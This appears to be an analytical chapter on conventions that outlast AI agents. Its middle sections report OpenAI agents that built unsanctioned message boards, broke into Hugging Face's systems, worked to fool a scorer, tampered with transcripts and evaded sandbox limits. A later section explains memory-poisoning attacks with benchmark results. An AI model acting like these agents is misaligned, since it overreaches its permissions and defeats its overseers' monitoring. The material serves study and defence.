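Mehdizadeh and Hilbert's experiments, like those of Ashery and colleagues, show agreement within a single run. Each agent took part in about 200 interactions and remembered at most ten, so the agreement outlasted the memories that began it. But the researchers never replaced an agent. A newcomer with an empty memory would choose almost evenly among the ten letters, so replacing all sixteen agents at once would effectively restart the experiment. Replacing them one at a time might preserve the convention, as it did for a while among Jacobs and Campbell's volunteers.

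### Devices and notes that outlast their makers

SwarmWorld has something the naming games lack, which is a world where work stays in place after its maker moves on. Pal, Wang and Buehler placed 200 agents on a grid of 72 by 54 cells with scattered materials, workshops, and recurring droughts, storms and pollution. The agents had to build devices and write the programs that control them. According to Soha, the researchers compared four arrangements:

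- Agents could talk, publish notes, teach, trade and edit one another's programs.
- Agents could not communicate, but could inspect devices and copy their programs.
- Agents could not communicate, copy programs or see who had made a device, and noticed only physical changes in the world.
- A hundred agents each worked alone in a separate world, and the researchers took the best result on each measure.

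Envisioning's *SwarmWorld* (2026), a reference entry on the study, reports that most reuse of technology began when an agent observed an existing device. The devices therefore worked as blueprints. Agents also took on different work without being assigned it. Some roamed in search of materials while others stayed near the devices to build and maintain them, and agents switched roles over time. Downes (2026), a Canadian education researcher, quotes the paper's description of the result as "persistent, modular technological neighborhoods".

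The researchers then withdrew every agent and exposed the devices to new disturbances. *200 AI cùng tiến hóa, tạo “nền văn minh” khó sụp đổ*, an article on the Vietnamese site Kiến Thức, gives scores for how well the devices kept providing their services. The shared world of the third arrangement scored 0.0446, about 25% more than the best isolated world, which scored 0.0356.

This is good evidence that the devices lasted, but it doesn't show that a convention did. No new agents came to the abandoned village, so nobody could take up its designs or its division of labour. The 25% advantage also comes from a setup where agents could not copy programs, so it cannot measure the value of blueprints. A turnover test would send a second population into the finished village and a third into an empty one, then compare what the two groups built and how they divided the work.

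In TerraLingua, a simulated world built by Cognizant's AI lab, agents have limited lifespans and newcomers gradually replace them, but what they write stays in the world after they die. Cognizant's *What Happens When AI Agents Build Societies* (2026) describes notes about food locations and routes that other agents later found. Because generations overlap and nearby agents can talk, a convention could pass between generations through conversation as well as through notes. Its survival would not by itself show that the notes preserved it.

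### Traces without memory

In Khushiyant's foraging simulation, agents that could read traces but remember nothing did worse than agents that moved at random. This looks discouraging because a new session also begins with no memory of its own. The scores below are averages over 50 runs, each with seven agents on a 15-by-15 grid for 100 steps.

| What the agents had | Average score |
|---|---|
| Private memory and traces | 1,654 |
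| Private memory only | 1,564 |
| Random movement | 1,117 |
| Neither memory nor traces | 927 |
| Traces only | 910 |

Khushiyant concludes that agents need memory to interpret traces, and that without it they follow outdated signals to food that is already gone. The scores don't support the second claim well. Agents with neither memory nor traces also did worse than random movement, and they had no signals to misread. The 17-point gap between them and the agents with only traces could easily be due to chance (p = 0.65). Something else in how these agents chose their moves probably held both groups back, and the traces made little difference.

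The result also changed in crowded worlds. With 500 agents on a 50 by 50 grid, agents with only traces scored 104.6 and those with memory scored 75.0, although the agents with traces each collected less food. These scores are not on the same scale as those in the table. Under the earlier formula, the food alone would have been worth about 371 points. The advantage must therefore come from exploration and coordination, which barely affected the earlier scores.

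The agents in Khushiyant's simulation are programs that follow fixed rules and read only a place, a type and a strength, whereas the language models in the Tampere experiment could use entries they had not written. The simulation also never replaces its agents, so it does not test whether conventions persist.

### A hundred turnovers in a decaying store

The best evidence of persistence across full turnover comes from Jones and Hauert. Each of their agents lost its entire context at the end of every cycle, so every cycle began with entirely new sessions. Only the store and the agents' inboxes carried over, and both decayed. After about three cycles, the letters and digits in an entry became increasingly likely to turn into garbage, and at about sixteen the system deleted the entry.

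Under the steady decay of the trace equation, with ρ = 0.1, about 19% of a trace is left after 16 rounds. In this store nothing is left by then, so no agent could be reading a founder's note in cycle 20. Anything that lasted longer had to pass through derived entries. To check for that transmission, a tester would otherwise have to delete the founders' entries by hand.

Five of the runs combined Claude Sonnet 4.5, Kimi K2 and Gemini 3 Flash, and five used two copies of Kimi and one of Gemini. The system prompt told the agents to be curious and creative, and to explore and play. Each agent could write up to 5,000 characters per cycle, and together they invented worlds, rituals and running stories.

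Jones and Hauert searched this text for distinctive names, phrases and invented words. To count as persistent, a term had to span at least 20 cycles, appear at least ten times, and never go unused for more than ten cycles. Many terms met these criteria, and names lasted longest, with some appearing in nearly every cycle for almost the whole run. Invented words rarely lasted more than a few tens of cycles. In one run the common terms included Aetheria, Lyra and Kael, and in another they included Cathedral, Geometer and Grammarian.

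The researchers set aside any term that appeared in more than one run, because the models might favour it. Each run was a new group with its own store, so the other nine runs serve much the same purpose as the condition with new agents and a wiped store. The filter can still let through a term the models favour, since a name they produce in one run out of twenty has about a 32% chance of appearing in exactly one of ten runs. But a mild preference would not make new sessions use a name in nearly every cycle of one run while no session in the other nine used it at all. Inheritance through the store or the inboxes explains this pattern much better.

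The method also picks up some noise, as its most common terms include "Earth", "Latin" and "Unlike", which are not really traditions. In a second analysis that did not depend on particular words, Jones and Hauert cut each run's text into short passages, represented their meanings as vectors, and looked for sequences of themes that recurred more than 15 cycles later. All ten runs had more of this structure than shuffled versions of the same text, though the size of the effect varied about fivefold between runs.

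The experiment did not include a store without decay, so it cannot show whether decay helped the conventions last by forcing agents to rewrite them. The agents were also told to play, which gave them an obvious reason to continue a story they found. A coding agent with a bug to fix may have less reason to follow its predecessors' conventions. The same models returned every cycle, so the experiment tested whether conventions survive new sessions but not whether they survive a change of model.

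The missing controls would be easy to add, because these agents keep nothing between cycles. An experimenter could make two copies of the Aetheria run at cycle 50, then empty the store and every inbox in one copy and replace each "Aetheria" in the other with a name from a different run. If the next agents dropped the name in the first copy and adopted the substitute in the second, the stored text would be the only plausible reason the name had lasted.

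## Reconstructing what formed on the agents' message boards of 2026

Unlike Jones and Hauert, who chose their agents, their store and the length of their runs, investigators in 2026 were studying something nobody had designed. Agents that OpenAI was training and testing had set up message boards in services meant for other purposes. The investigators had to work out from what was left of the boards which conventions and roles had formed and how durable they were.

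### From one note to a message board

The agents worked in separate containers, each on its own task, and OpenAI gave them no official way to contact one another. But they shared Artifactory, a service for installing software packages, and many used the same credentials for it. On 12 May 2026, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, an agent in a training run needed a protein database file it could not reach. It reasoned that an agent elsewhere might have the file and left a note: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" The next day, other agents exploring the service began to find such notes, and over time they added their own requests and replies.

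Some channels began as stores of notes that weren't meant as messages, which readers then turned into channels, as in the Tampere experiment. When OpenAI reviewed past training runs, it found agents that had written notes into shared infrastructure as a kind of external memory or to test a system. Other agents came across the notes, sometimes inferred that they weren't alone, and started using the service to collaborate.

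On 27 June, OpenAI's responders traced suspicious network activity to an evaluation whose agents were using Artifactory as an improvised message board. On-call staff advised that the evaluation did not need to stop. Heavy agent traffic then brought Artifactory down late on 4 July. OpenAI took it offline on 5 July and started a fresh copy the next day. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) cites OpenAI's assurance that the change erased every message on the old board.

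New evaluations began on 7 July, and by 17:00 UTC the next day some agents were exchanging messages again. Around 23:00, an agent that did not know about this exchange started a second board in another part of Artifactory, and that board became the main one.

OpenAI had accidentally run something close to a turnover test, with new agents and a wiped store, and the board came back. The habit may still have been inherited, because the main model had trained while the first board existed, and its weights may have kept what the wipe removed from the store. The May agents had written text into files, but the July agents put their messages in folder names. The July agents seem to have started out inclined to look for one another and then built most of their conventions from scratch.

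### What the investigators had to work with

Two employees of METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which studies how to keep them safe, spent six days at OpenAI in late July and August. They investigated what happened after OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity test in which each agent must break into a program through one specified flaw.

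METR found that roughly 1,200 of those agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files to the main board between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mostly to learn how the test would score them. They used exposed credentials and software flaws to enter the company's production systems. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

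The totals depend on what counts as a message. OpenAI's copy of the board held about 1.2 million entries, most of them fragments of files that agents had split into hundreds or thousands of pieces. METR identified about 6,000 files and about 63,000 other messages. Counting every entry would overstate the traffic about seventeenfold compared with counting each file once.

METR then matched messages to about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. In a random sample of 100 non-file messages, it found the exact action behind 93 and the likely source of six more. Its earlier drafts had relied on about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of intrusion. OpenAI later estimated that this set covered only about 30% of the relevant activity. While working from the smaller set, METR mistook "PHASEONE", a word that recurred on the board, for a project phase.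 The fuller set showed that PHASEONE was an agent and one of the board's main organisers.

Even the fuller record has weaknesses. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the units of text a model reads, so METR delegated most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. These agents made errors, some of which METR caught late. They often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript they were reading, and they may have made the group look more coordinated than it was. METR could not rule out that the analyzing agents had deliberately misled it.

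METR also could not query the internal model, which OpenAI had deactivated. The agreed investigation period ran from 26 June to 13 July, but nearly all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. OpenAI could redact non-public details from the report, though METR says nothing important to its conclusions was missing, except where it notes otherwise.

METR and OpenAI differ on how far the agents tampered with the records. METR estimates that agents altered small parts of about 7% of the transcripts. The alterations it found were obvious small tests, but it could not rule out subtler ones. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see.

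### Names, message types and mailboxes

The agents chose their own names, often from their tasks. PHASEONE10841, which founded the main board, made its name from part of its target program's name and the number of the flaw. METR could trace almost any message to the agent that wrote it and found that a name usually referred to the same agent throughout.

The board's most visible convention was to begin messages with "zz". The tool that agents normally used to read the cache listed entries in reverse alphabetical order, so the prefix placed messages above the ordinary contents. When the founder first opened the cache, it saw a repository that happened to be called "zzhacked", and METR suspects that this gave it the idea.

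A label such as ASK, ANSWER, INFO or OFFER usually followed the prefix. Many messages also included the names of the sender and the addressee, and a word under which to post the reply. METR sorted the board's contents by text patterns like these.

| Type | Number, 7–13 July |
|---|---|
| Information or ideas | 37,386 |
| Questions or requests | 19,261 |
| Results | 6,716 |
| Files | 5,161 |
| Coordination | 3,810 |
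| Automated logs | 3,115 |

Questions and requests were very common on the first evening, and shared information dominated later. Only about 5% of the sorted non-file messages were about coordination, so most of the traffic was agents reporting what they had found or asking for help. The percentage is rough because the messages were sorted by text patterns, which may misclassify an assignment worded as a question.

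The mailboxes show how hard it can be to tell copying from reinvention. On 9 July, an agent created a folder where others could leave messages for it and announced it on the board, but nobody used it. About five hours later, an agent called 23619E found the top level of the board too crowded and set up its own inbox. It noted in its reasoning that this departed from the existing convention, and METR believes the first mailbox did not inspire the second.

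Another agent's inbox appeared about eight hours after 23619E's. Within seven minutes, a third agent inspected the new inbox, decided in its reasoning to use the convention, and created its own. This is the earliest clear case of copying that METR found. The agents' reasoning suggests that at least two agents invented the inbox independently, and no agent seems to have copied the first one. Someone who saw only the folders and their dates would probably conclude instead that the idea had spread from the first inbox to the rest.

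### Holds, vetoes and signatures

The agents used the words HOLD, VETO, owner and STOP to manage shared files and tools. In one case, a team had agreed that only agent B would write a shared file to the cache. The file vanished and B stopped responding. Agent D had a backup but hesitated to break the single-writer rule. D looked at how long a third agent had waited before stepping in on an earlier occasion, announced a countdown, and uploaded the backup when no one vetoed it. When B returned, it thanked D and held off writing.

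A veto could also stop an action. One agent considered emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, and first asked the board for consent or a veto. Another agent vetoed the email because it judged that it would be social engineering (manipulating a person to get into a system), and the first agent dropped the plan.

Other cases went less well. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to object to a higher-stakes proposal, then went ahead. Another found that someone had apparently overwritten its files despite its HOLD. A third noticed many agents violating a hold and decided to keep to it anyway.

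In *The Crowd in the Machine*, Simon (2026) compares the incident with research on how people behave when a disaster cuts off their usual means of communication. Simon, who works in security at Microsoft and used to study such crises, relied on published accounts because he did not have the full transcripts. He classes HOLD and VETO as emergent norms, which are rules that a group creates and spreads without a central authority.

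Simon does not claim that the agents enforced these norms. Showing that they did would take a systematic analysis of how widely and for how long they complied, and how they responded to violations. The case of the overwritten files supports his caution. The agent that had issued the HOLD planned to change the files back and post a VETO, which would have corrected the damage without penalising whoever had caused it.

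For most of the week, any agent could post under any name. On 13 July, one agent reported that it had accidentally impersonated another and triggered an unwanted response. Some agents then began to sign their messages cryptographically, so that readers could check whether the holder of a particular key had written them. By the end of the day, at least 19 agents had posted keys, and the board held 429 signed messages. METR found several agents that verified signatures, and one that seems to have trusted a signature without checking it.

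A signature identifies who wrote an entry but doesn't show that the entry is true. Simon's main example is a mistake that shaped much of the agents' work. The paper on ExploitGym led them to expect that the scorer would examine their transcripts and reject any answer they had obtained in an unintended way. They repeated this to one another and spent days trying to get around the check, which OpenAI was not running. According to METR, the agents could have received full marks by submitting answers they had worked out within hours of founding the board. Their agreement added no evidence because they were repeating the same untested reading of the same document.

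### A founder and its successor

PHASEONE10841 concluded that its task was impossible, then posted its first message, asking for ideas. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages, not counting files. Newcomers often reacted with excitement, and one wrote, "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board".

About ten hours after the founding, an agent with the same task and a much larger remaining budget found the board. It called itself PHASEONE[big] (the brackets mark METR's replacement for a redacted part of the name) and asked the founder for its notes. The founder posted a file of findings and current projects, reasoning that the newcomer could take over the research. PHASEONE[big] learned from the file that the founder had already inspected one piece of code, so it did not repeat the inspection.

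The file passed on both knowledge and a role. The founder was still running and could answer questions, so the handover was more like a colleague's briefing than like leaving a new session with only the notes from one that had ended.

PHASEONE[big] later sent hundreds of assignments. METR estimates that these made up about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active, falling from nearly 20% on 9 July to about 5% by 11 July. Agents that received an assignment often delegated parts of it. Of 30 agents that METR sampled at random, nine had received work that began with PHASEONE[big], so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 15% to 50%.

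Simon calls this an emergent hierarchy, but only in the sense that some agents directed others for a while. He finds no evidence of stable ranks, enforceable commands or control over resources. The estimates fit this, since agents other than PHASEONE[big] made about nine tenths of the assignments even while it was active. During the attack on Hugging Face, the agents JAN183411 and LILY took on coordinating roles, and PHASEONE[big] played a smaller part.

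Direct orders also seem to explain only some of the participation in the attack. METR's analysis agents examined 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and recorded every reason each one gave. Ninety-seven wanted access to the scorer or information about it, 25 cited an assignment or a division of labour, and 21 mentioned helping peers or the group. METR did not have time to check these classifications carefully. If they are roughly right, most agents joined because they shared a goal, and they learned from the board where others were making progress.

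### Agents that risked their own tasks

Some agents ran experiments that could end their own runs but might teach the others something. On 9 July, for example, agent 53927 agreed to try an action that might crash its container beyond recovery. It announced the test and never reported back. Within about ten minutes, other agents warned everyone not to repeat it. The transcript of 53927 ends right after the experiment.

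PHASEONE[big] later assigned long-running agents to find others with little budget left and persuade them to volunteer. Some of these recruiters applied considerable pressure. One agent, KAM1196A, had promised to run an experiment and then tried to postpone it. Another agent urged it to keep its word, arguing that the result could save hundreds of others. KAM1196A's reasoning suggests that it gave in, though METR did not confirm that the experiment took place.

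An agent called 49903 rejected such a trade-off. It had invented one of the riskier kinds of experiment, and other agents tried it on themselves at its suggestion. When its own turn came, it estimated that the risk to its task outweighed the small benefit, and it cancelled the experiment minutes before submitting its answer.

Many volunteers mentioned peers or the collective in their reasoning, and one called its own contribution altruistic. Simon concludes that their behaviour meets the observable criteria disaster researchers use for altruism. He leaves the motive open because the agents' own accounts of it may be unreliable.

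Some of the volunteers also believed they had little to lose. They were near the end of their budgets, or they called themselves "poisoned", meaning that they had seen an answer they were not supposed to have and expected the scorer to reject them. The imaginary transcript check therefore made sacrifice seem like a small loss. EARLY[big] is harder to explain this way, because it had a very large budget left and hesitated for that reason until other agents persuaded it to go ahead. It also believed it was poisoned, and METR could not determine how its experiment ended.

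### What remained when the coordinators stopped

Around 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the board stopped running at the same time. The eleven agents that METR's analysis had identified as the most important coordinators of the attack were all gone by early that day. Activity on the board fell sharply. METR does not know why the runs ended but suspects that an outside process killed them, because it saw no agents discussing a shared deadline.

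Many agents besides the coordinators stopped, so the number of messages would have dropped even if the survivors had carried on exactly as before. The attack had also produced little that helped with the scorer, and Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July. The fall in messages therefore does not show that the structure depended on its coordinators. A better measure of durability would follow only the surviving agents and compare how much each posted before and after the coordinators stopped, whether it still respected holds, and where its assignments came from.

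Some coordination continued after the earlier leaders were gone, with a new coordinator and a new convention. On 13 July, an agent called CDA23 was directing others, and it introduced its signing scheme largely to prove who had issued a HOLD, a GO or a VETO. Some of the remaining agents may have known the old practices from their own sessions, so this does not show that the stored messages alone preserved those practices.

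The strongest sign of persistence comes from after 13 July, just outside the period METR studied, when a later set of agents rediscovered the board and adopted the first wave's message signing. METR mentions this later wave but did not investigate it. If the first agents had all ended by then, the signing scheme would count as persistent structure.

OpenAI copied the board on 20 July, and the copy's entries run to 19 July. METR counted only 44 more coordination messages and 66 more questions in the full copy than in the entries up to 13 July, but 694 more files. The later agents may have used the board mainly to pass files around. The full copy also has about 6,600 more uncategorised entries, so the later agents may also have written in formats that METR's text patterns did not recognise.

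### The German wiki

A second group of agents gathered publicly on DseWiki, a 25-year-old German-language wiki about programming that had received only about 20 edits in the previous decade. Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen published the primary analysis, *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, in September 2026. By Simon's account of their findings, the agents were working on timed web-research tasks and had permission only to read the internet, but they found a way to post on the wiki and used it to share answers and ways around their restrictions. The investigators could not determine whether the tasks were part of training or evaluation.

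Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reports 18,000 messages under 3,700 self-given names over six weeks, while Fortune (2026) puts the period at roughly two months. ICTbusiness' *OpenAI Agents Utilize Dormant German Wiki as Coordination Hub* distinguishes about 18,000 posts from nearly 17,000 edits that the researchers attributed to agents. About 98.5% of those edits came from Microsoft Azure, a cloud service that OpenAI often uses. The use of Azure and names such as "OpenAIResearcher" support the attribution to OpenAI's agents, although anybody can choose a name and many other companies use Azure.

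The number of agents may also differ from the 3,700 names, since one agent could have used several names or several agents could have shared one. For the package cache, METR could resolve such doubts by tracing messages to transcripts. The wiki's page history shows what was posted under each name, but not what the agent behind a post had read or why it acted.

The wiki contains a clear example of a convention that formed in response to a threat. When a moderator began deleting the agents' pages in alphabetical order, agents created backup copies whose names began with "ZZZ" so that they would be deleted last. The similar "zz" prefix on the package cache had a different purpose, which was to bring messages to the top of a list. Both prefixes exploited alphabetical order, which is enough to explain their similarity without any contact between the groups, though an auditor might take them for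 one inherited convention.

*Agents coordinating without being told to*, an account of the case by the software company noze, reports that agents also left instructions on the wiki for whoever would arrive next. If each session lasted only as long as a timed test, the wiki must have had many successive sets of readers in six weeks, far more than the cache had in five days, and would be the better place to look for conventions that outlast the agents who started them. A researcher could date the first use of each page format or phrase, then check whether agents posting under later names kept using it after the earliest names stopped appearing. De Marzo and colleagues, whose study appears to concern the same wiki, attribute the agents' behaviour to copying in their title.

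There is much less public evidence about roles. Simon found no documented hierarchy or self-sacrifice on the wiki. This may reflect a real difference between the groups, or only the lack of transcripts.

The agents also met on sites other than DseWiki. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes volunteers who kept finding more sites after the first report. Fortune (2026), in an article on those sites, says that researchers regard the agents there as a separate group from the one that attacked Hugging Face. It quotes Slade Byrd as saying that the agents were active both before and after the period his team had first described. Any start and end dates for the wiki group are therefore provisional.

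### Individual models or the group

OpenAI begins its explanation of the cache incident with the agents' individual tasks. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 (22%) that no model has ever solved. These unsolved tasks made up 93% of those the agents discussed on the board. Stuck agents kept exploring until they found the board, while agents that could solve their tasks seem to have had little reason to look for outside help.

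Being stuck is not quite the same as having an impossible task. The test's creators estimate that 30–40% of the tasks cannot be solved through the specified flaw, more than the 22% that no model has solved. Models may have reached correct answers to some of these tasks by unintended routes.

OpenAI found that agents with higher reasoning settings, which let them work for longer, also joined the board more often. The effect of working longer is difficult to separate from the effect of the tasks, because an agent with an unsolvable task is also more likely to use up its whole budget. Separating the two would require comparing agents that had spent the same amount of effort on solvable and unsolvable tasks.

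Neither cause explains why stuck agents turned to one another. OpenAI trains its models to collaborate through an official tool, and it believes the habit spread to improvised channels when the tool was unavailable. In one training run that contributed to the internal model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed fairly constant, but more serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply. OpenAI's explanation fits the board's quick return after the wipe. It also fits the wiki, but as Simon points out, the two groups share a developer, so they are not independent confirmations.

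OpenAI also cites messages from peers as a cause, which cannot be explained by looking at single models alone. On the morning of 11 July, about 20% of the agents on the board were taking part in the attack on Hugging Face. After one agent confirmed a way to read files there, the figure rose to over 90%. The agents counted on the board for the later figure include 533 that had been there for at least four hours before the attack began, and more than 90% of those joined in. Their models and original tasks stayed the same while the contents of the board changed.

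METR argues that the group reached results that even long-lived agents of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. The clearest examples are experiments whose results appeared only after an agent had ended its own run. A lone agent could not have learned from these, whatever its ability, because no agent would have been left to read them.

METR's claim about the group's other achievements rests on judgment, because METR did not test how far a single agent could get. METR also notes that the agents never found the general method they sought for fooling the scorer, and that some coordination may have distracted them. The group could do things its members could not do alone, but it used much of that ability on a check that did not exist.

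Simon suggests that these boards differ from Moltbook, a social network for agents, because their agents shared a consequential task. One large study of Moltbook found that conversations were shallow and agents rarely returned to their own threads. He also cites evidence that such a task is not enough. In Silo-Bench, a set of problems that agents can solve only by combining what each knows, agents communicated actively across more than 1,600 runs but often failed to combine their information. On the hardest problems, groups of fifty or more never succeeded.

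The individual and group explanations are compatible, but they suggest different remedies. If the main cause is the model, better training and instructions should help. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that its production software and system prompt could reduce agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. That result concerns break-ins, so agents under the same instructions might still form a message board. If the main cause is what agents read from one another, giving each agent a separate cache should prevent most of the effect, even without changing the model.

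The most direct test would be to run the internal model on the same tasks with a shared cache and with private caches, as the Tampere researchers did with their key-value store. Outside investigators cannot do this while OpenAI keeps the model deactivated and encrypted. They could test a different model to measure how much a shared cache adds, but that would not show how much of the July board came from training alongside the first board.

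## Tracing how a poisoned entry spreads to its readers

The belief in a transcript check spread among the agents on OpenAI's package cache without anyone planting it. In *memory poisoning*, someone places an entry in an agent's memory to mislead any agent that later retrieves it. An auditor who finds such an entry in a shared store has to work out which sessions read it, what they did as a result, and what they wrote afterwards.

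### One false entry from start to finish

Suppose a company's accounting agents share a memory store. An outsider edits a public help page to wrongly say that invoices under €1,000 need no second approval. One agent reads the page while looking up something else, and the claim then passes through five stages.

1. **Writing.** The agent saves the claim as a useful fact, without noting that anyone can edit the page.
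2. **Storage.** The memory system shortens the note and indexes it under "invoices".
3. **Retrieval.** Weeks later, an agent with a €900 invoice searches the store and gets the note.
4. **Action.** The agent pays the invoice without asking for a second approval.
5. **Rewriting.** The agent saves a procedure for paying small invoices, which has no approval step.

The procedure is a derived entry. It mentions neither the help page nor the note, so a search for either would miss it, and it stays in the store if someone deletes the note.

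The claim can be stopped at any stage. The first agent may not save it, the search may not return it, or the second agent may check the company's rules before paying. That last check seems weak in practice. *AgentCanary* (2026), a security evaluation of twelve models, reports that many agents appear to trust retrieved memories without rechecking them.

A memory system may make a poisoned entry more influential by distilling it into a general lesson, which searches then rank higher and readers take more seriously (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026, *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents*).

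### Direct reach and derived spread

The *direct reach* of an entry is the number of sessions that retrieve it. Its *derived spread* is the number of new entries that agents write under its influence, including entries based on earlier derived entries. A session that reads the payment procedure but not the note is outside the note's direct reach, although it acts on the same false claim.

An illustrative calculation, with invented numbers, shows why the two need separate counts. Suppose 30 sessions retrieve a false entry before someone removes it, and 10% of them write a derived entry. If n is the number of sessions that retrieve each entry and q is the share of them that write a derived one, each entry produces on average

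R = n × q = 30 × 0.10 = 3

new entries. If every derived entry attracts 30 readers of its own, the first generation has 3 derived entries, the second 9 and the third 27. With the original, that makes 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 = 40 entries. Deleting the original leaves 39.

The spread shrinks from one generation to the next only if R is below 1, which here means a rewriting rate below 1 in 30, or about 3.3%. At a rate of 2%, R is 0.6 and the whole family averages 1/(1 − 0.6) = 2.5 entries, including the original. Faster removal also lowers R. If someone removed every false entry after nine sessions, R would be 0.9 even at the 10% rate, but they would have to find the derived entries as quickly as the original.

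A poisoned entry can also fail to spread by chance. If each of 30 readers has a 10% chance of writing an entry derived from it, there is about a 4% chance that none of them will (0.9^30 ≈ 0.04). One poisoned entry's failure to spread is therefore weak evidence that the next one will also fail.

The calculation probably overstates growth in a real store. Producing the 39 derived entries takes 390 retrievals, but searches often return entries on the same subject together, so later generations would share readers. Derived entries may also state the claim more weakly than the original or omit part of it.

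Still, derived entries can cause much of the damage. Lin and colleagues describe an experiment by Shang and others in which an agent learned new skills from earlier ones over several rounds. Removing the harmful source skills recovered little of the lost performance. Removing all their descendants as well recovered more, but not all of it.

### Why a store differs from a chain of messages

When agents pass a claim by message, each sender has to be running and reaches only the agents it contacts, so an investigator can follow the claim from sender to recipient. A single write to a shared store can reach every later session that retrieves the entry, even if the writer has ended and the readers never exchange messages. A message log would not show this spread, so the investigator needs a record of which sessions read which entries.

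*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah et al., 2026) studied ideas that prompt the agents who adopt them to pass them on. In one setup, agents met in pairs, exchanged messages and then lost their context, so only an agent's own files could carry an idea to its next meeting. If an idea is passed on at each meeting with probability p, it tends to spread when an agent meets more than 1/p others. The calculation above gives the same threshold, with retrievals in place of meetings.

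The researchers followed some ideas through ten of these meetings. Several kept spreading but lost their original content because each agent retold them in its own words. In a shared store, the thirtieth reader may still find the original wording next to the retellings. Searching for that wording would find the original and the closest retellings but could miss the rest.

The transmission rate also depends heavily on the agents. Harmful ideas spread less well than benign ones, and a brief warning in the system prompt made agents almost immune. An auditor should therefore not apply a rewriting rate measured in one group of agents to another.

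A false claim can pass between agents even if each has a private memory. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) describes a case in which Alice's assistant summarises a report for her. She later uses the report to draft a handoff document, which Bob's assistant reads. The document connects the two assistants, although they never communicate and neither can see the other's workspace.

### How false entries get into memory

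Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, identify four channels through which an agent's long-term memory gets written:

- The agent follows an explicit instruction to save something. The instruction may come from a document the agent is reading, and the agent may still treat it as an order.
- The system prompt tells the agent to keep useful information, and the agent decides that some outside content qualifies.
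- The program condenses a long history into a summary, which may mix trusted and untrusted material.
- The agent turns a completed task into a reusable procedure.

They also list nine vulnerabilities that make these channels exploitable. Two are limits of the models, which do not reliably separate instructions from data or track where a statement came from. Two are faults in prompts, namely vague rules about what to save and summaries made without regard to source. The other five are in the surrounding system, which does not check entries before storing them, mixes all sources in one context, lets outside content influence when summarising happens, does not check new skills, and lets agents improve skills by building on earlier versions.

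The fifth system fault can produce derived entries without further effort by the attacker. If a procedure contains a false step but runs without an error, the agent may treat the run as evidence that the procedure works. Each revision then builds on the false step, and later steps may depend on it.

Dash and colleagues built MPBench, a benchmark of 3,240 cases, to measure how often poisoning works. Each case has two sessions. In the first, an agent does an ordinary task that exposes it to outside content containing a false instruction, and the researchers check whether the instruction has entered its memory. In the second, they ask a related question and check whether the instruction influences the response. They tested two agent systems, OpenClaw and HERMES, both running the model GPT-OSS-120B.

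| Average across types of attack | OpenClaw | HERMES |
|---|---|---|
| False instruction entered memory | 34.25% | 66.67% |
| It influenced the later session, where it had entered memory | 17.40% | 64.70% |
| Both happened | about 5% | about 43% |

The last row is the product of the two rates for each type of attack, averaged across types. Dash and colleagues call the first rate "attack success", but on OpenClaw most false instructions that reached memory had no measured effect later.

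The model was the same in both systems, so the gap probably comes from how they handle memory. HERMES saves material more readily and loads its memory into the system prompt at the start of each session, while OpenClaw retrieves memories only when the agent runs a search. The more widely a system loads memory automatically, the closer an entry comes to reaching every session directly.

These rates assume that a relevant question comes up later, because the researchers wrote one for every case. They also come from a single model. In part of the benchmark, the researchers gave the agent the misleading content directly, labelled as external, instead of having it use a tool to fetch it. MPBench has only one follow-up session per case, so it cannot measure derived spread.

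### Poison over many sessions

In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) tracked poison for longer. One agent worked through a series of tasks in office software, travel, banking or Slack. Each task was a new session, in which the agent first retrieved memories from a common store and finished by writing to it. In the main experiment, the researchers poisoned one tool result in the first session and ran the remaining sessions normally. They built 155 such series and tested five memory systems.

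They measured the poison's effect on behaviour in two ways. *Behavioral reach* is the share of runs in which the agent carried out the attacker's aim in at least one later session. *Task-level behavioral reach* is the share of all later tasks in which it did so. For example, if each of 10 runs had 20 later tasks, and 4 of those runs had one affected task each, behavioral reach would be 40% and task-level reach 2%.

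When the researchers had not tuned the poison to the memory system, a system called A-MEM had the highest behavioral reach (45.70%) and the highest task-level reach (21.02%). The table gives results for all five systems when the agent ran on GPT-5.6 Luna and stayed within one kind of work.

| Memory system | Runs that stored some poison | Later tasks that retrieved poison | Later tasks affected | Runs affected |
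|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98.9% | 89.8% | 21.0% | 45.7% |
| Memora | 97.9% | 86.2% | 20.4% | 38.7% |
| Letta | 98.9% | 64.9% | 15.3% | 16.7% |
| Graphiti | 98.4% | 33.4% | 7.8% | 24.7% |
| Mem0 | 60.8% | 56.7% | 7.9% | 14.5% |

Finding poison in a store is weak evidence of how many sessions it reached. Graphiti stored it in almost every run but returned it in only a third of later tasks. In one banking run the researchers inspected, Graphiti had stored the poison's exact text but left it out of the facts it returned to the agent. Even when a task retrieved poison, the agent carried out the attacker's aim only about a quarter of the time in four of the systems, and about a seventh of the time with Mem0.

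Systems can rank differently in the last two columns. Poison affected more runs with Graphiti than with Letta, but the share of affected tasks was about twice as high with Letta. In the Letta runs that were affected, the poison seems to have kept influencing the agent. That would fit Letta's design, which keeps some memories in a core section that is included in later sessions regardless of what the agent searches for.

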